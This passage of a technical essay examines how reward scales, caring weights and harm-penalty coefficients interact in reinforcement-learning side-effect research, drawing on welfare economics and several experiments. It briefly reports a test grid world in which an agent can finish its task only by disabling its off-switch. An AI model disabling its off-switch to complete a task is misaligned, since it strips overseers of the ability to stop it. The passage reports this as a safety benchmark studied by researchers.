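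A constant below 1 would have kept every step's reward negative, and the proposition would still have held. But the proposition fails with discounting, even without an added constant. At γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 on every future step adds up to only 10. For an agent one step from the exit, leaving scores −1 − 0.9 · 30 = −28, which is worse than the −10 for staying forever.

In that situation a constant in the bystanders' rewards matters too. Suppose someone adds 30 to the return that others can expect, so that it becomes 0 instead of −30. Leaving now scores −1, and the agent leaves, although the bystanders' preferences are the same as before. Under the conditions of Proposition 1 the same shift would have made no difference, because it adds an equal amount to every policy that finishes. (Rules that reward the agent according to whoever is worst off depend on such constants for another reason,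 as they compare people's levels of welfare.)

Timing the extra term differently avoids the problem. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe an objective that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 to protect an agent's own ability to do future tasks. Its extra term adds the full value of a state if the agent ends there, and a fraction 1 − γ of that value on every step before the end. An agent that stays forever among states of equal value therefore receives (1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = 1 times that value, the same as if it had stopped. If we apply this timing to the bystanders in the example above, with their original return of −30, leaving scores −28 and staying scores −37, so the agent leaves.

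### Which changes keep the trade-off intact?

Potential shaping of the task reward is safe if terminal states have potential zero. Write F for the shaping term. Then

(R + F) − λH = (R − λH) + F,

so shaping the task reward is the same as shaping the whole objective, and its optimal policies stay as they were. This works for every harm function and every λ. A designer can therefore add hints that help the agent learn its task faster without altering how much harm it accepts.

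The weaker guarantee that a change preserves the best behaviour for the task alone is not enough. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 chooses once among a fast option, a careful option and doing nothing.

| Option | Harm | Task reward A | A − harm | Task reward B | B − harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Careful | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both task rewards rank the options in the same order, so without a penalty the agent would choose the fast option under either. With the penalty, it chooses the careful option under A and the fast one under B. The careful option wins only if its task reward is less than 4 units below the fast option's, and the size of that gap doesn't affect which action is best for the task alone.

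Skalse and colleagues define the full set of changes that keep the optimal actions for a task, which they call optimality-preserving transformations. A new reward R₂ belongs to the set if there is some function Ψ, which assigns a number to each state, such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. The expectation E is over the possible next states. Ψ serves as the new value function, and the condition says that optimal actions achieve that value while all others fall short of it by any amount. In the example above, every option ends the task, so Ψ is 10 at the start and 0 afterwards. The careful option may then receive any task reward below 10, and so may doing nothing.

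This matters for anyone who learns a task reward from demonstrations and then adds a harm penalty. Skalse and colleagues prove that watching an optimal policy, even one that takes every optimal action some of the time, determines the reward only up to these transformations. The demonstrations show that the fast option is best for the task, but not whether the careful one is nearly as good. They are therefore enough for an agent that will only do the task, but can be useless for deciding how much harm it should accept along the way. A learned reward can pass the usual test of success in reward learning and still have this problem. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, for example, counts a reward as recovered if it leads to the same optimal policies as the true one.

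It is possible to work out how much more a designer needs to know. Suppose two task rewards R₁ and R₂ lead to the same optimal policies whatever function of the agent's steps the designer subtracts from both. They must then do so when the designer subtracts R₁ itself. What remains of R₁ is zero on every step, which makes every policy optimal, so every policy must also be optimal for R₂ − R₁. This requires a value function V with

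E[R₂ − R₁ + γV(s′)] = V(s)

for every action, and that is potential shaping with Φ = −V, except that the equation holds only on average over the next states. So the changes that are safe for every harm term at a fixed λ are potential shaping and any shuffling of reward among the possible results of an action that keeps the action's expected reward the same.

Skalse and colleagues find exactly this set of changes for a Boltzmann-rational policy with a known β. Such a demonstrator makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse that option is than the best one. Unlimited demonstrations of this kind would provide enough information to add a harm penalty later, while perfect demonstrations would not. The result assumes that the demonstrator fits the model exactly, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely for people.

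Even potential shaping can be unsafe when applied to the bystander's reward. In the version of the caring objective where others begin after the agent has finished, the agent's final reward depends on the value of the state in which they start. Shaping lowers that value by the state's potential. Suppose the acting agent can leave a key near the entrance, where the next agent needs 20 steps to finish, or far from it, where the next agent needs 30. At −1 per step, these starting states have values of −20 and −30 for the next agent. To help that agent learn, its designer gives the first state a potential of 15 and the second a potential of 0. The next agent's optimal policy stays the same, but the values become −35 and −30. If both places are equally convenient for the acting agent, it now leaves the key far away, and the next agent needs ten more steps.

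## Does giving a bystander equal weight mean equal concern?

A designer who sees no reason to favour the agent over a bystander might set both caring weights to 1. This works well in the Craft World experiment. Returning the key on the way out and letting the second agent use it first both score −58, while leaving with the key scores −147, so the second agent always gets to use the key.

Dividing all the second agent's rewards by 100 leaves its preferences and routine unchanged, but its three returns become −1.23, −0.33 and −0.25. Returning the key still lowers the acting agent's return by 1, but now raises the second agent's by only 0.9. The first switching value rises from 1/90 to 100/90, or about 1.11, and the second from 1 to 100. At equal weights, leaving with the key scores −25.23 and returning it scores −25.33, so the acting agent leaves with the key. If the second agent's rewards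 were instead multiplied by 100, an acting agent with equal weights would wait up to 800 steps to save the second agent eight.

Equal weights have a clear meaning if the rewards share a unit. In the kitchen tests that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues added in 2022, each agent loses 1 point of reward for each action it takes, and both weights are 1. The acting agent therefore takes an extra step whenever this saves the next cook more than one step. For example, it closes the fridge because the next cook can't make a meal if the food has spoiled.

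In another of their experiments, each agent receives a reward of −1 per step, and a neighbour receives −20, representing her feelings, if anyone walks through her garden. With a weight of 1 on the neighbour's rewards, the acting agent walks round the garden. With a weight of 10, it builds a fence, for which it receives −50. If the designer had multiplied all the neighbour's rewards by ten, the agent would have built the fence at a weight of 1.

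Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents may gain rewards at very different scales. They write that a designer could try to correct for this through the caring coefficients but may find it hard to determine suitable values. The problem also affects how they judge their results. In another version of Craft World, an agent with a high caring weight carries extra materials for the next agent, which greatly reduces its own reward and raises the other's only a little. The two agents' average reward falls, and the researchers remark that too much caring isn't best for the collective. If the second agent's rewards had been on a large enough scale, the same help would have raised the average.

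### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Economists call this the problem of interpersonal utility comparisons. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, introduces it with the example of someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and has to judge which friend would enjoy it most. People make such judgements all the time, but they know their own feelings by introspection and other people's only indirectly. Many economists and philosophers have concluded that these comparisons are meaningless, and Harsanyi names Lionel Robbins as a very influential opponent.

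Observing people's choices doesn't show whether equal weight means equal concern. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) notes that two people with identical preferences over lotteries may have different levels of utility, because preferences don't determine the zero point or the scale of a utility function.

Harsanyi nevertheless thought the comparisons meaningful. On his account, people's utility functions differ because their genes, education and experience differ. If psychological laws connect these characteristics to utility, a single function

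V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

gives the utility of any person i, where Aᵢ is the person's position, including their resources, and Rᵢ lists their psychological characteristics. We know little about V, so our estimates will sometimes be badly wrong, particularly for people from very different backgrounds. But an estimate can be wrong only if there is something for it to be wrong about.

The 1955 paper adds, as a principle of inductive logic, that we have no grounds to suppose two people differ in their capacity for satisfaction if they are alike in every observable respect. A designer who applied this principle to two robots of the same build and behaviour would ignore the fact that one robot's engineer wrote its rewards in hundreds. The principle gives much less guidance for comparing a robot with a person, because they differ in almost every respect.

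Another proposal, from *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, takes as its unit the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth. It adds an axiom that if at least half the people perceivably prefer an option, their preference outweighs the others' contrary preferences when those are too slight to perceive. From this it derives an unweighted sum of utilities. The drawback is that people with finer perception count for more. If one person can distinguish 100 levels of happiness between misery and bliss and another only 10, the first person's rise from misery to bliss counts ten times as much.

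### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 paper is also the source of a theorem that seems to justify adding utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three premises. The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for everyone taken together, meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. So does each person's own ranking. And if everyone finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, then L is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if at least one person finds it better. This last premise is a Pareto condition. It follows that the overall ranking has a utility function of the form

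W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where uᵢ is person i's utility function and every weight aᵢ is positive. In the version given by Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, it is enough that two lotteries are equally good overall whenever everyone is indifferent between them, but then nothing rules out a negative weight.

A case with two people, Ana and Ben, shows why W has to be a weighted sum. By the Pareto condition, two lotteries are equally good overall if each person has the same expected utility in both, so W depends only on the pair of expected utilities. Suppose W is 0 for the pair (0, 0), 3 for (1, 0) and 2 for (0, 1). A coin toss between the last two gives Ana and Ben 0.5 each. Because W is an expected utility, its value for the coin toss is the average of 3 and 2, or 2.5. Any other option that gives them 0.5 each must also have a W of 2.5, which equals 3 · 0.5 + 2 · 0.5.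 Repeating the argument with other lotteries gives W = 3u₁ + 2u₂ for every pair (u₁, u₂).

We can't tell from the weights 3 and 2 whether Ana counts for more than Ben, because the weights depend on the scales of the two utility functions, just as caring weights do. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 3 and Ben's by 2, both weights become 1. If we instead divide Ana's by 100 and leave Ben's alone, the weights become 300 and 2. Neither change affects the overall ranking. Greaves notes that the plain sum therefore represents the ranking only if each person's utility function is suitably chosen. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to an AI that acts for a whole population, likewise fixes one function per person before adding them. A designer who accepts the three premises has a reason to use a weighted sum, but still has to choose the weights.

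Mongin quotes the economist Amartya Sen as asking in 1986 for an argument for utilitarianism that yields weights independent of the utility functions, and in particular weights of 1. Mongin answers by considering a rule that takes any list of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions and returns an overall ranking. Suppose the rule's rankings always meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and the Pareto condition, and suppose it ranks any two options only by the utilities people assign to those two. Mongin proves that if the options are varied enough, a single set of weights works for every list. If the rule must also treat people symmetrically, the weights are equal.

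A rule of this kind has to treat the size of the numbers as information about people, and so does a designer who sets all caring weights to 1 in advance and lets others supply the reward functions. The outcome is even-handed only if everyone supplying a reward function uses the same unit. Otherwise, anyone can get a robot favourable treatment by writing larger numbers.

### Does a sum of utilities measure welfare?

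Sen and the economist John Weymark also questioned whether the utilities in the theorem measure how well people's lives go. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012, a chapter first published in 1991), Weymark describes Harsanyi's results as axiomatisations of "weighted utilitarian" rules. The dispute is over whether such rules add up welfare or something else.

Suppose welfare comes in definite amounts, and Ana and Ben are both cautious about risking it, so each ranks lotteries by the expected square root of their own welfare. One plan gives each a welfare of 4, and another gives Ana 9 and Ben 0. Their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are 2 and 2 under the even plan, and 3 and 0 under the uneven one. The even plan has the higher total utility, 4 to 3, but the uneven plan has the higher total welfare, 9 to 8, so a utilitarian who adds up welfare would choose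 the uneven plan. According to Sen and Weymark, Harsanyi had given no reason to equate these utilities with welfare.

Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted the formula to represent people's interests by their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities but refused to call those utilities welfare. Harsanyi saw no benefit in this. Sen thought people could judge the size of a welfare difference by introspection, even when it didn't show in their choices.

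Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds. She argues that, before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one exact scale, so Harsanyi had no separate quantity to confuse with utility. He proposed a way to make the word precise and then asked whether utilitarianism, understood that way, was true. If she is right, the square-root example assumes too much by giving Ana and Ben definite amounts of welfare that their choices under risk don't reveal.

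But Greaves accepts another criticism that matters more for caring weights. Even if von Neumann–Morgenstern utility correctly measures each person's welfare differences, it comes from each person's ranking separately, so it provides no common unit between people. Harsanyi's theorems then support at most a weighted sum of welfare. In the key example, the designer could know exactly how the second agent's own gains and losses compare with one another, and still not know whether its loss of 90 outweighs the acting agent's loss of 1.

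The philosopher John Broome, as Nebel quotes him, has suggested that the quantity of people's good gets its meaning in such a way that the total equals the general good. One would first decide which outcomes are better overall and then choose units that make the sums match that ranking. Equal weights would then be correct by definition, so they couldn't help a designer decide whether the agent should return the key. Nebel rejects Broome's view and prefers an independent way of comparing people.

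### Which comparisons does each rule need?

Harsanyi's dictionary article distinguishes comparing differences in utility, such as whether Ana gains more from the concert than Ben does, from comparing levels, such as whether Ana is worse off than Ben. Ranking options by their total utility requires comparing only differences, because adding a constant to Ben's utilities raises every option's total equally without changing their ranking. A rule that favours whoever is worst off, such as the maximin principle associated with John Rawls, requires comparing levels.

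Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose a worst-off rule as one version of their objective. When the acting agent finishes, it receives its own reward plus

γ · minᵢ αᵢVᵢ,

where Vᵢ is the return agent i can expect from then on. Suppose the acting agent can leave a key near Ana or near Ben, both places are equally convenient for it, there is no discounting, and the weights are 1.

| Place for the key | Ana's return | Ben's return | Lower return | Ben's return + 25 | Lower return after the change |
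|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Ana | −10 | −30 | −30 | −5 | −10 |
| Near Ben | −20 | −22 | −22 | 3 | −20 |

With the original returns, the agent leaves the key near Ben. If someone adds 25 to both of Ben's returns, the agent leaves it near Ana, although Ben still prefers the key near him by as much as before. In both cases, the plain sum of returns is 2 units higher when the key is near Ana.

The lowest return and the acting agent's own reward must also be in comparable units, because the formula adds them. With the original numbers, leaving the key near Ben raises the lowest return by 8, so the agent would walk five extra steps to leave it there. If we halve both bystanders' returns, Ben is still the worst off wherever the agent leaves the key, but the gain is only 4, so the agent no longer walks the extra steps.

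In this formula, raising Ana's caring weight can make the agent attend to her less. A higher weight lowers her figure when returns are negative, which draws the agent's attention to her, but raises it when returns are positive, which has the opposite effect. If Ana can expect 10 and Ben 12, equal weights make Ana the worst off, so the agent attends to her. Doubling her weight turns her 10 into 20, and the agent then attends to Ben.

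Comparing levels is more demanding for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities than comparing differences, as Harsanyi shows. Suppose Ana in situation A is exactly as well off as Ben in situation B, and Ana in a better situation A′ is exactly as well off as Ben in B′. Then Ana's gain from A to A′ equals Ben's gain from B to B′, which provides a common unit. Two matching temperatures similarly determine how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. (Normalising each reward by its range treats everyone's worst outcomes as a match, and everyone's best outcomes too.)

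A common unit is necessary even with a single bystander if the agent doesn't know what the bystander wants. The formulas of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues then average over possible value functions, weighting each by its probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ben wants the key by the entrance and a 10% chance that he wants it by the exit. If the first value function assigns 10 to the entrance, and the second happens to use a larger scale and assigns 100 to the exit, the entrance scores 9 and the exit 10, so the agent leaves the key by the exit, where Ben probably doesn't want it.

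### A product in which the scales cancel

Some rules do without a common unit. The best known comes from John Nash's work on bargaining in 1950. Write d₁ and d₂ for the utilities that two parties would have at a baseline, usually the result if they reach no agreement. Among the options that leave both better off than the baseline, Nash's rule chooses the one with the highest product of gains,

(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂).

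Suppose someone replaces u₂ by cu₂ + b, with c positive. The baseline d₂ becomes cd₂ + b, so the second party's gain is

(cu₂ + b) − (cd₂ + b) = c(u₂ − d₂).

The constant drops out, and every option's product of gains is multiplied by c, so the choice stays the same. The same calculation works for the first party.

A designer can also set caring weights by raising each party's gain to a power. Changing a party's scale still multiplies every option's score by the same number, so the powers keep their meaning. With equal powers, the agent gives up 1% of its gain whenever doing so raises the other party's gain by slightly more than 1%. If the bystander's power is twice as large, the agent gives up nearly 2% for the same increase.

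The designer has to choose a baseline instead of a scale. The next table applies the rule to the three Craft World policies using three different baselines. A dash marks a policy that leaves an agent below its baseline.

| Baseline for acting agent, second agent | Leaves with the key | Returns the key | Lets the other go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40, −123 | 16 · 0 = 0 | 15 · 90 = 1,350 | 7 · 98 = 686 |
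| −123, −40 | – | 98 · 7 = 686 | 90 · 15 = 1,350 |
| −24, −123 | 0 · 0 = 0 | – | – |

With the first baseline the agent returns the key, and with the second it waits. The third baseline is the outcome when the acting agent takes the key with it. No other outcome is better for both agents, so the acting agent keeps the key. If the designer uses the agent's selfish behaviour as the baseline, the rule gives a bystander no protection whenever sparing the bystander would lower the agent's own reward. Dividing the second agent's rewards by 100 changes none of these choices.

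The rule also ignores how much each party has at stake. Suppose one plan saves Ana six minutes and spares Ben two weeks of pain, and another saves Ana three minutes and spares Ben three weeks. If their utilities rise in proportion to the minutes and the weeks, the products are 12 and 9, so the rule chooses the first plan. Ben suffers for an extra week so that Ana can save three more minutes. The rule would make the same choice if the plans saved Ana six years and three years, because it removes all differences of scale between the parties, including real differences in how much they have at stake.

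By Harsanyi's theorem, a rule that isn't a weighted sum must break one of the three premises. Nash's rule breaks the one about the overall ranking, which includes the independence condition. Under that condition, a coin toss between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. Nash's rule ranks gains of 9 for Ana and 1 for Ben equally with gains of 1 and 9, since both have a product of 9. But it ranks a coin toss between them higher, because each person's expected gain is 5 and the product is 25. Greaves notes that some philosophers and economists doubt whether an overall ranking must meet such conditions, and many people would consider a coin toss the fairest way to decide. Nash's rule does complicate training, however, because a product of two totals can't be split into separate rewards for each step the way a sum can.

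### Valuing the other's position by the agent's own reward

Another way to get a common unit is to assume that the bystander has the same reward function as the agent. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an agent built on this idea, inspired by the golden rule. The agent first learns the value of its own situations in the usual way. Then, at each step, it imagines a state in which it and the bystander have swapped places, and estimates the reward it could expect there. It chooses its actions by a weighted average of its own value and this imagined value. The weight on its own value is a "selfishness" setting between 0 and 1.

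Equal weight keeps its meaning when the designer rescales the reward. Multiplying the agent's rewards by 10 makes both the agent's value and the bystander's value ten times larger, so the agent's best action stays the same. Harsanyi writes that interpersonal comparisons would pose no problem if everybody had the same utility function, and the method assumes that everybody does.

Bussmann and colleagues tested it in two grid worlds. In one, a robot shares a room with a wandering cat, receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays operative, and can harm the cat or be harmed by it. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they also learned more slowly, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. In the other world, a robot and a human collect batteries, and each battery is worth 0.1 less to its collector than the one before. The rewards were most equal when the robot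 gave its own value and the human's the same weight. The assumption holds in this world because the researchers gave the human the same reward schedule as the robot.

Giving a bystander equal weight does not ensure equal concern when the robot and the bystander want different things. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may receive a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat has no use for this. A considerate robot might therefore give up some of its own reward to move the cat next to a socket. Harsanyi warned against this kind of mistake in 1955, saying that we should judge another person's position by that person's attitudes and tastes, not our own. In his later notation, the robot values the cat's position using the robot's characteristics when it should use the cat's.

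The kitchen tests show how a similar assumption about abilities can harm someone. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared their agent with one that values the next cook's task as though it had to do that task itself. When the next cook was allergic to peanuts, this agent took one step to clean the kitchen, which would have been enough for itself, but not the two steps needed to disinfect it, so the cook couldn't prepare a meal. In another test, the agent was tall and put the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter cook who came next needed an extra step to get it.

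Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the robot could learn what the other agent wants, for example by inferring a reward function from that agent's behaviour. The robot might then learn that cats don't care about sockets. But the learned reward would no longer be the robot's own, and its scale would depend on the learning method's assumptions. So the designer would again have to decide how many units of the cat's reward equal one unit of the robot's.

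## How do penalty coefficients behave in experiments?

A designer who can't work out how many units of one reward equal one unit of another can still try several coefficients and keep one that leads to acceptable behaviour. In such a sweep, researchers train the same kind of agent repeatedly with different values of λ, and record how well each agent does its task and how much damage it causes. A sweep usually keeps the scale of the task reward fixed, but its results also help predict the effect of changing that scale, because by the λ/c rule, raising λ tenfold has the same effect on the optimal policies as dividing the task reward by ten.

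### A limit set by the goal reward

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested their AUP method in five small grid worlds. Each world tested for one side effect, such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. They varied the penalty coefficient λ (0.67 by default), the discount factor and the number of auxiliary reward functions. They kept the task reward at 1, which the agent earned by reaching a goal cell in four of the worlds and by saving a vase on a conveyor belt in the fifth.

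They found that an agent with λ above 1 never reaches the goal. To see why, write Qᵢ(s, a) for the amount of auxiliary reward i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty is

P = Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward. Every Qᵢ(s, a) is therefore 0, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, and P is 1. So the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal and 0 for standing still. At λ = 0.67 it gains 0.33 by reaching the goal, but at any λ above 1 it gets more reward by standing still.

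With a goal reward of 10, the agent would receive 10 − λ, and the limit would move to λ = 10. The agent may give up slightly below the limit, because λ also multiplies the smaller penalties for moves along the way. The default of 0.67 would have the same effect as 0.067 did before. Turner and colleagues report that small values of λ lead to side effects in the world with the crate, so an agent with the default λ might start pushing the crate into the corner.

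Multiplying the auxiliary rewards by ten doesn't change the penalty, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten. A penalty of 1 always means a change as large as the agent's whole ability to pursue the auxiliary rewards, and λ is the amount of task reward that offsets it.

The best λ also differed between worlds with the same goal reward. In one world the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, and the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and fail its task. The basic version of AUP, which learns by trial and error, left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. In the worlds with the crate and the person, it reached the goal only with a λ below 1. A version that plans nine steps ahead got the best outcome in all five worlds at λ = 0.67, because its penalty included the delayed effects of disabling the switch.

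### The same coefficient on different tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of much larger grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells in these worlds live or die depending on their neighbours, so an agent can destroy a delicate pattern just by walking past it. The paper measured side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end of an episode with what they would have become without the agent.

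The researchers raised the penalty coefficient λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 over the last 3.9 million of 5 million training steps. They chose their settings on one task and then used them on three others. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
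| Building patterns (used to choose the settings) | 28% | Higher |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The same coefficients removed 72% of the side effects on one task and only a quarter on another. Some of this difference may be chance, since the same settings removed just under half in a separate sweep on the first task. That sweep also included final values of 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at 1 and 5.

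The 2020 version of AUP no longer divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary rewards, so its λ also depends on the scale of those rewards. The smaller λ in SafeLife (0.1, compared with 0.67 in the earlier grid worlds) therefore doesn't mean that SafeLife needs a lighter penalty.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes further sweeps in SafeLife, again with the task reward unchanged. When the task was to remove patterns, the exact value of λ hardly mattered as long as it was small. From about 0.35 upwards, task performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to almost nothing. No value in between gave both good performance and few side effects.

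When the task was to build patterns, every agent did worse than one that does nothing, according to the score

75 · reward + 25 · (1 − length/1000) − 200 · side effects.

This score is itself a weighted sum with a fixed harm coefficient of 200, in which one unit of side effects cancels about 2.7 units of reward. With a much smaller coefficient, some of the same agents would have scored above zero.

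In the navigation task, the agent only had to find the exit. It could pass through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones, where new random growth soon hides any damage. Larger penalties reduced the side effects, but the agent did not reliably learn to take the yellow route at any λ. Changing the discount factor made little difference.

### Making the hazard cost smaller

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) changed the scale of the harm on purpose. The agent moves around a grid with four holes in the middle. Its only task is to explore, which means spreading its visits over states and actions as evenly as possible. The harm is 50 for each visit to a hole and −0.001 for each visit to any other cell, and the average harm should not exceed zero. If it exceeds zero by x, the agent's objective falls by βx², where β plays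 the role of λ.

With a cost of 50 per hole, Wolf and colleagues tried β = 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. They then cut the cost to 2, left the −0.001 unchanged, and tried β = 0.013, 0.025, 0.125 and 0.25. These coefficients were about 25 times as large, to match the 25-fold cut in cost. They report that they needed the larger values to get similar results, and conclude that β should depend on the scale of both the exploration objective and the cost.

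The larger coefficients do not exactly offset the smaller cost. Because the penalty is squared, dividing x by 25 divides the penalty by 625, so it is still 25 times weaker after the coefficient is multiplied by 25. The −0.001 also stayed the same, which loosened the limit, so the agent may now spend about 50 of every 100,000 steps in a hole instead of 2. The experiment therefore changed both the units and what counts as safe. All the reported runs with the smaller cost used the larger coefficients, so they don't show how badly the old coefficients would have done.

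The results were similar anyway, probably because this kind of penalty can work even with a poorly chosen coefficient. Once the average cost is zero or below, the penalty is zero whatever β is. With the original cost, Wolf and colleagues found that the agent explored about equally well over several orders of magnitude of β, while violations of the limit kept shrinking as β grew. In contrast, an agent that maximises R − λH is penalised for every unit of harm.

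### The penalty depends on the environment too

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) asked how large a penalty must be to make an agent avoid danger as far as possible, whatever its task reward. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and can either reach its goal in two steps or enter an unsafe state in one, with the episode ending in both cases. The agent chooses the unsafe state because it loses only 1 point that way, instead of 2. To change its choice, the designer has to make it lose more than 2 points for entering the unsafe state. If the agent lost 10 points per step, the loss for entering the unsafe state would have to exceed 20.

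For the general case they give a formula. Except where the lowest ordinary reward is already worse than this, the penalty should have a size of

(R_max − R_min) · D/C,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. D is the longest time an episode can be expected to last under any policy that is sure to end it. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 in the example above, where nothing is random, and approaches 0 as chance takes over.

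In this formula, the range of rewards accounts for the units and D/C accounts for the environment. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the range by ten but does not change D/C. If the rewards run from −0.1 to 1 and D is 10, the penalty is 11 when C is 1 and 22 when C is 0.5.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty above a certain threshold makes the optimal policy as safe as possible. They also claim that any penalty below it makes the optimal policy unsafe, but that can't be true in every environment. If the goal is one step away and the unsafe state is two, an agent that loses 1 unit of reward per step goes to the goal even without an extra penalty for the unsafe state.

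Researchers tested different penalties in a grid with a patch of lava, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 per step. The agent had a 25% chance of slipping, which replaced its chosen action with a random one, and the lava penalties ranged from 0 to 5. Agents with small penalties ended up in the lava more often, and agents with large ones took longer to learn. In another test, the agent set the penalty itself from its running estimates of how good and bad its situation could get. It set larger penalties as the researchers raised the chance of slipping from 0 to 50%, although the task reward stayed the same. A designer who moves a robot from a dry floor to a wet one may therefore need a new penalty even if the reward units haven't changed.

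*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 and also found large differences between environments. In each environment, the researchers looked for the largest multiplier up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned without a penalty. In CarGoal, even 0.3 was too large. Multiplying the task reward by ten does not change the result under the 75% rule, but adding a constant to every return can. A fall from 10 to 7 is a loss of 30%, but if both returns are 100 higher, the same fall is a loss of less than 3%.

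### Lowering the coefficient in steps

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue that λ generally has to both set how strongly the penalty restrains the agent and convert the penalty's units into those of the task reward. They suggest that AUP is an exception because its penalty already measures utility. But the limit on λ in the AUP experiments depends on the size of the goal reward, so λ has to convert units there too.

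Designers often start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) warned in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that this may not be safe, because a designer might lower λ a million times without effect, then skip all the safe values in the next step and reach a dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues credit them with the point that the useful range can be very small, and add that a search with a fixed step size might always jump over it.

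The following example has such a range.

| Plan | Task reward | Harm | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 4.5 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 24 | 5 | −1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Reckless | 45 | 10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

The careful plan is best only when λ is between 4.2 and 4.8. A designer who lowers λ from 10 in steps of 1 sees an agent that does nothing at 5 and a reckless one at 4. If the task reward were ten times larger, the careful range would run from 42 to 48, and the designer could easily find it in steps of 1.

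Lowering λ by 10% at a time would find the range on any scale, because 4.8 is about 14% more than 4.2, but it could miss a narrower range. Sometimes there is no range to find. If the careful plan earned only 20, the agent would go straight from doing nothing to the reckless plan at λ = 4.5. Armstrong and Levinstein describe another such case, in which any action has a large impact that the agent can predict.

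*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared five fixed values of λ on a simulated drone task, where a cost of up to 1 counted as safe. The costs were 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0 and 0, so the sweep was too coarse to find a value that used some of the allowed cost without exceeding the limit.

### A changed optimum or changed learning?

Lindner and colleagues consider only side effects that would remain if an oracle could find the optimal policy for any reward function, which excludes those caused by the learning algorithm. The same distinction applies to rescaling one term of an objective. Rescaling can change which policy is optimal, but it can also change how the algorithm learns, and therefore which policy it finds.

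A simple gradient-based algorithm repeatedly adjusts the agent in the direction that improves the objective, in proportion to the gradient. Multiplying the whole objective by ten makes each adjustment ten times larger but doesn't change the optimal policy. Wolf and colleagues used such an algorithm in their grid world. It worked with a step size of 0.01, but 0.1 seemed too large for it to learn well. Multiplying the whole objective by ten and keeping the step size at 0.01 would have had the same effect as raising the step size to 0.1.

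A larger penalty can also slow learning without changing the result much. In the same grid world, training took about 2,200 rounds with β = 0.005 and about 10,000 with β = 100, but the final agents explored about equally well. In SafeLife, raising λ gradually lets the agent learn its task before the penalty becomes large. If the penalty is too large too early, the agent may learn to do nothing.

Some results must come from how the agents learn, because they would be impossible for optimal agents. An agent that earns less task reward at a higher λ without causing less harm can't be optimal, because its policy from the lower λ would score higher. Weights & Biases found this in the pattern-removal task, where performance fell before safety improved and both were worse at intermediate values of λ. A penalty also can't raise an optimal agent's task reward, but AUP agents earned 111% of the unpenalised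 reward in one SafeLife task. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have acted like reward shaping and helped the agent learn. Both arguments assume that the agents were trained on the same reward and harm that the researchers measured, which is only roughly true in SafeLife.

To separate the two effects, a researcher could train agents on four objectives.

| Objective | Optimal policies | Overall size of the objective |
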